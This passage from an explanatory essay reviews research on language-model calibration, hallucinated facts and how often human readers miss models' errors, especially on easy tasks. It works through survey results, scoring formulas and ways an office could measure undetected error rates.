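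A confidence score given as a whole number from 0 to 100 is also too coarse for very high accuracy targets, because it can't separate an answer with a 99.5% chance of being right from one with a 99.99% chance. An office that tolerates only one error in 10,000 would need a finer score and enough data to show that differences at the top of the scale match real differences in accuracy.

Training can also affect confidence directly. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. They argue that learning to predict text naturally makes a model well calibrated, but that this calibration comes with errors. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, so if it appears only once in the training text, a base model will often give a plausible but wrong date.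 They estimate that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the base model will get at least 20% of all birthdays wrong.

Users cannot see how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. A question about Albert Einstein's birthday has the same form as one about an obscure researcher's, but models rarely get Einstein's wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The instruction did not stop the model from answering, but a user who asked more than once would have had reason to doubt the answers because they disagreed.

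Some systems can avoid errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. A payroll office could come close to this by sending every recognised sum to a calculator and refusing other requests. The system's safe region would be narrow, but staff could know its limits without relying on a model's confidence.

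Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of the argument in *Nature* in May 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, which has some reason to present the problem as one for the whole field. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, GPT-5 produces significantly fewer confident falsehoods, especially when it reasons, but still produces some. Such a drop could come from the model knowing more or from it declining to answer more often. To tell which, a user needs the shares of right, wrong and declined answers at each level of difficulty. A model that often declines questions about obscure facts but never declines easy ones would have a high overall abstention rate, yet give no warning when it gets easy questions wrong.

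## Whether people catch the errors

When a model gives no warning about an easy question it gets wrong, the remaining safeguard is the person who reads the answer. A set of tasks on which the model makes some errors could still be safe if people reliably spotted them. What counts then is the share of answers that are wrong and that the reader accepts:

undetected error rate = model's error rate × share of errors missed

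If a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and readers miss 40% of those errors, 2% of all its answers are undetected errors. Halving either rate halves that share, so better checking can help as much as a more accurate model.

The error rate and the miss rate have to describe the same questions, however. Suppose that on half of an office's questions the model is wrong 1% of the time and staff miss 10% of its errors, and that on the other half the figures are 9% and 70%. The averages are still 5% and 40%, but the undetected error rate is 3.2%, not the 2% you get by multiplying the averages, because the model makes most of its errors on the questions where staff are worst at spotting them. An average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to easy tasks, and researchers need to measure the miss rate at each level of difficulty.

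### What participants missed in the 2024 study

In their second survey, S2, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people catch models' errors. Participants, mostly non-experts recruited through Prolific, marked each output as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or chose "unsure". The dangerous case is an incorrect output that a participant marks as correct. Someone who chooses "unsure" has not caught the error, but has a reason to look the answer up.

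If human-perceived difficulty were a good guide, people should miss almost no errors on easy items, because the model would make fewer errors there and people would be better at catching them. The researchers found this in only two of the five task sets. The last column below is our own description of what a checker has to do.

| Task set | Region with few missed errors | What checking takes |
|---|---|---|
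| Addition | Easy sums only | Doing the sum again |
| Anagrams | A wider range | Comparing the letters and recognising the word |
| Cities | None | Knowing the other cities nearby and their sizes |
| Science | None | Knowing the science |
| Transforms | None | Comparing the output with the original text and the instructions |

Even these two regions are only roughly safe, since the study sets no tolerance for missed errors.

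Participants did no better on hard items. They could tell that an item was hard, but they did not reject more answers as difficulty rose, even though the models were wrong more often. Zhou and colleagues call this over-reliance. Wout Schellaert, who co-wrote the study, said in a statement from UPV, the researchers' university, that "user supervision to correct errors is not the solution".

According to Futurism, participants misjudged the answers between 10% and 40% of the time. Those misjudgments may include correct answers that people wrongly rejected, so the figure can't be used directly as the miss rate in the formula.

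### Why an easy question can be hard to check

Anagrams are the clearest example of a task that is hard to solve but easy to check. Most people find it very hard to unscramble 15 letters, but anyone shown the answer can compare the letters one by one. A longer word makes the puzzle much harder but the check only slightly longer. People usually check addition by doing the sum again, so checking is as tedious as solving. This difference probably explains why the anagram region was wider.

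A hasty check can miss errors in both anagrams and addition. o1-preview turned "myyum" into "mummy", a real word made of the right three letters, but with three m's and one y where the puzzle has two of each. 3995 is a wrong answer to 3913 + 92, but it ends in the right digit and is about the right size.

City questions are harder to check because the reader has to rule out alternatives. To confirm a model's answer for the largest city within 27 km of Toronto, the reader must know that the city is within that distance and that no other city in range is larger. A reader who knows of a larger one can reject the answer, but failing to think of one doesn't confirm it.

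Omissions cause a similar problem in the transforms. One item gives the medical history of a patient who takes three drugs and can't take several others named in the text. The model has to list the prescribed drugs alphabetically. A neat list that leaves out one drug looks as good as a complete one, and the reader can find the omission only by going back through the history, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save.

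People can also make the same mistake as the model. In the car wash poll, more than a quarter of respondents chose to walk. They would presumably have accepted "walk" from a model, however closely they read its answer.

Even a competent checker may reasonably decide that an easy answer isn't worth checking. The expected benefit of a check is the error rate times the share of errors it would catch times the cost of an error. If a model gets 0.2% of sums wrong, a check catches 60% of those errors and each error costs £100, the check is worth 12p, which pays for about 20 seconds of a clerk's time at £20 an hour. As the model improves, each check is worth less time, so the remaining errors are more likely to go through.

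### What people infer from a success or a failure

How carefully people check an answer probably depends on whether they expect it to be right, and they base that expectation on answers they have already seen. Vafa and colleagues studied how these expectations form, using 18,972 survey responses about questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate.

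For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. So the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to choose more of the survey questions. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Difficulty seemed to matter in some examples. A wrong answer to a basic question about colour would change what people expected on complex chemistry, but a right answer would hardly affect it.

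People could be badly wrong when they inferred from one correct answer that a model would get another question right. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics question about saving and spending became more confident that the model could do a short piece of arithmetic with negative numbers. Llama-2-70b got the arithmetic wrong, even though it answered the economics question correctly. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on a nearly identical one.

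Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how closely their results matched people's expectations. If a person puts a model's chance of being right at *b*, a right answer earns *b* points and a wrong one earns *α*(1 − *b*), where *α* sets how much wrong answers count. They divided the total by the highest possible score. An *α* of 1 corresponds to a user who relies on a model when its chance of being right is above 50%, and an *α* of 99 corresponds to a user who requires a 99% chance.

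| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score at 50% and the worst at 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for that ranking is weak. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and the last column implies that people would have given those questions a 61% or 62% chance of a right answer for every model. These estimates also came from BERT's predictions on a sample of 500 pairs. The score also penalises an estimate of 62%, even though a user who required 99% would not act on it. It is safer to conclude that people were about equally overconfident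 about the errors of every model tested.

In a study by Dreyfuss and Raux, ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% of 414 school mathematics problems right, while people averaged 67%. ChatGPT's results did not correlate with how many people failed each problem. Participants still raised their expectations of it more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one, and lowered them more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

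Experience only partly corrected this. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 55% of participants ended up choosing that policy and 34% gave the AI every problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Each group had just under 60 people, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that a less humanlike presentation can help people notice that an AI is weaker on easy work.

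All these participants learned whether each answer was right. Ordinary users often don't, and an error they miss looks like a success. Someone who uses a model with a 5% error rate and misses 40% of its errors will notice errors in only 3% of answers, and may then check even less. Missed errors could help keep expectations too high, and *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found that people tend to overestimate an AI's performance relative to their own.

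### How people react to easy errors they do notice

Some errors are odd enough to be obvious. Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, to test how people react to such errors. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. An answer about brands of baby food is just as useless and much stranger.

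They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations containing one of the two types of error. The stranger errors lowered people's beliefs about Dewey's performance by 80% more. Of the people who saw them, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the other type, and 1.3% went on to use the chatbot, compared with 3.3%, though that last difference is roughly nine people. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful. A developer therefore loses more trust from an absurd mistake than from a plausible one, even though the plausible one is more dangerous to a user who doesn't notice it.

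The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues tested whether errors on easy tasks also make people less willing to pay for an AI tool. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they couldn't choose hypotheses to fit the results.

| Hypothesis | Supported? |
|---|---|
| More errors lower people's bids | Yes: 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors |
| Easy errors lower bids more than hard ones | No |
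| The effect of easy errors is larger when there are several | No |
| Three easy errors lower bids at least as much as five hard ones, give or take 5 cents | Yes |
| One easy error lowers bids at least as much as three hard ones, give or take 5 cents | No, narrowly |

The fourth result is not evidence that easy errors lower bids more than hard ones. Going from three errors to five lowered bids by only about 2 cents, so bids after three easy errors would have been within 5 cents of bids after five hard ones even if difficulty made no difference.

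Bids also fell only slightly as the number of errors rose. A successful diagram earned 50 cents, so someone indifferent to risk who expected the demonstrated success rates of 90%, 70% and 50% to continue would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between the 90% and 50% rates, actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well.

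There were some signs that easy errors mattered. They significantly lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them. After five errors, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less if the errors had been easy, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs another test. The researchers suggest that people can accept a strange pattern of errors if it is clear. For example, a calculator doesn't work like a person, but its users know exactly what it can do. The errors in the experiment also followed a clear pattern, which may be why their difficulty had no significant effect on bids overall.

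### Whether warnings and confident wording change what people catch

A general warning that a model makes mistakes doesn't help readers tell which answers to doubt. Suppose readers see 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. They miss 20 of the errors and reject 5% of the right answers, or about 48. If a warning makes them more suspicious of everything, they might miss only 10 errors but reject 25% of the right answers, or about 238. They would catch 10 more errors but would have to recheck 190 more right answers, and many offices would soon go back to ignoring the warning.

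A model's wording can give readers some of the help they need to tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues compared 301 people's confidence in answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the models' internal confidence. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

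The researchers then had the models write explanations in three lengths and with three degrees of certainty. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the best evidence here that expressing confidence can help people catch errors, but the questions were unusual. The researchers chose them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to better results would naturally trust the answers too much. On easy tasks, the errors that remain may be ones where the model's confidence is high, and matching the wording to that confidence would make them more convincing.

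A wrong answer can also impair the reader's own judgement. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that bad advice from an AI can cut people's accuracy to a third while doubling their confidence. If that holds for easy questions, people may miss an error even when they could have answered the question themselves.

Other clues to an error don't depend on the model's confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues examine how explanations, sources and inconsistencies affect people's reliance on fluent but wrong responses. A source can make a hard-to-check answer easy to check, as a table of populations might for a question about cities. An inconsistency can reveal an error to someone who doesn't know the answer. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that a school needed exactly 737 buses and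 then answered 738, a reader could have spotted the contradiction without doing the division. But users can notice a contradiction only if the model shows its working and they read it.

### Experts with tools and a stake in the result

Participants in a paid online survey have little to lose if they miss an error, and most in S2 had no special knowledge of the subjects. An accountant checking her own client's figures would know more, have better tools and care more about the result. These differences are a serious objection to applying S2's results to professional work, particularly in science, where an expert could reject answers that the general public can't judge.

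In one respect, though, S2 probably overestimates how well people catch errors. Its participants had to decide whether each output was correct, which prompted them to look for errors. Few chatbot users are asked to do this, and they have the least reason to check answers to questions they find easy. S2's participants are a reasonable stand-in for the general public, who use the same chatbots as professionals.

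Dreyfuss and Raux cite two studies from 2023 in which experts misjudged when or how much to rely on AI. In one, highly trained consultants with access to GPT-4 became less productive overall when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. In the other, good AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' diagnoses because the radiologists gave them the wrong weight. These results are reason not to assume that professionals will catch errors the public misses, though both involve older systems and neither measures how often people miss errors on easy tasks.

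Tools help most where an independent check is easy. A calculator will expose every wrong sum, but people who use one to check every sum don't need the model's arithmetic. Checking is more useful when a task is laborious but its result is quick to test, as with anagrams. Zhou and colleagues also suggest using people's checking errors as training data, so that developers can penalise wrong answers that people tend to accept. They also propose training AI supervisors to review a model's output. Such a supervisor would need its own test, since it may share the model's weaknesses.

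An office can measure how well its staff catch errors by mixing answers it knows to be wrong into their normal work and counting how many they accept. If they catch all of 30 planted errors, the 3/*n* rule puts their miss rate below about 10%. If the model has also given 3,000 answers without an error, its error rate is probably below 0.1%. Multiplying the two limits gives one undetected error in 10,000 answers. Testing the model alone to that standard would take 30,000 answers. The combined figure is a little less certain, because both limits have to hold at once. It also depends on planting realistic errors, since staff who catch every absurd answer may still accept 3995.
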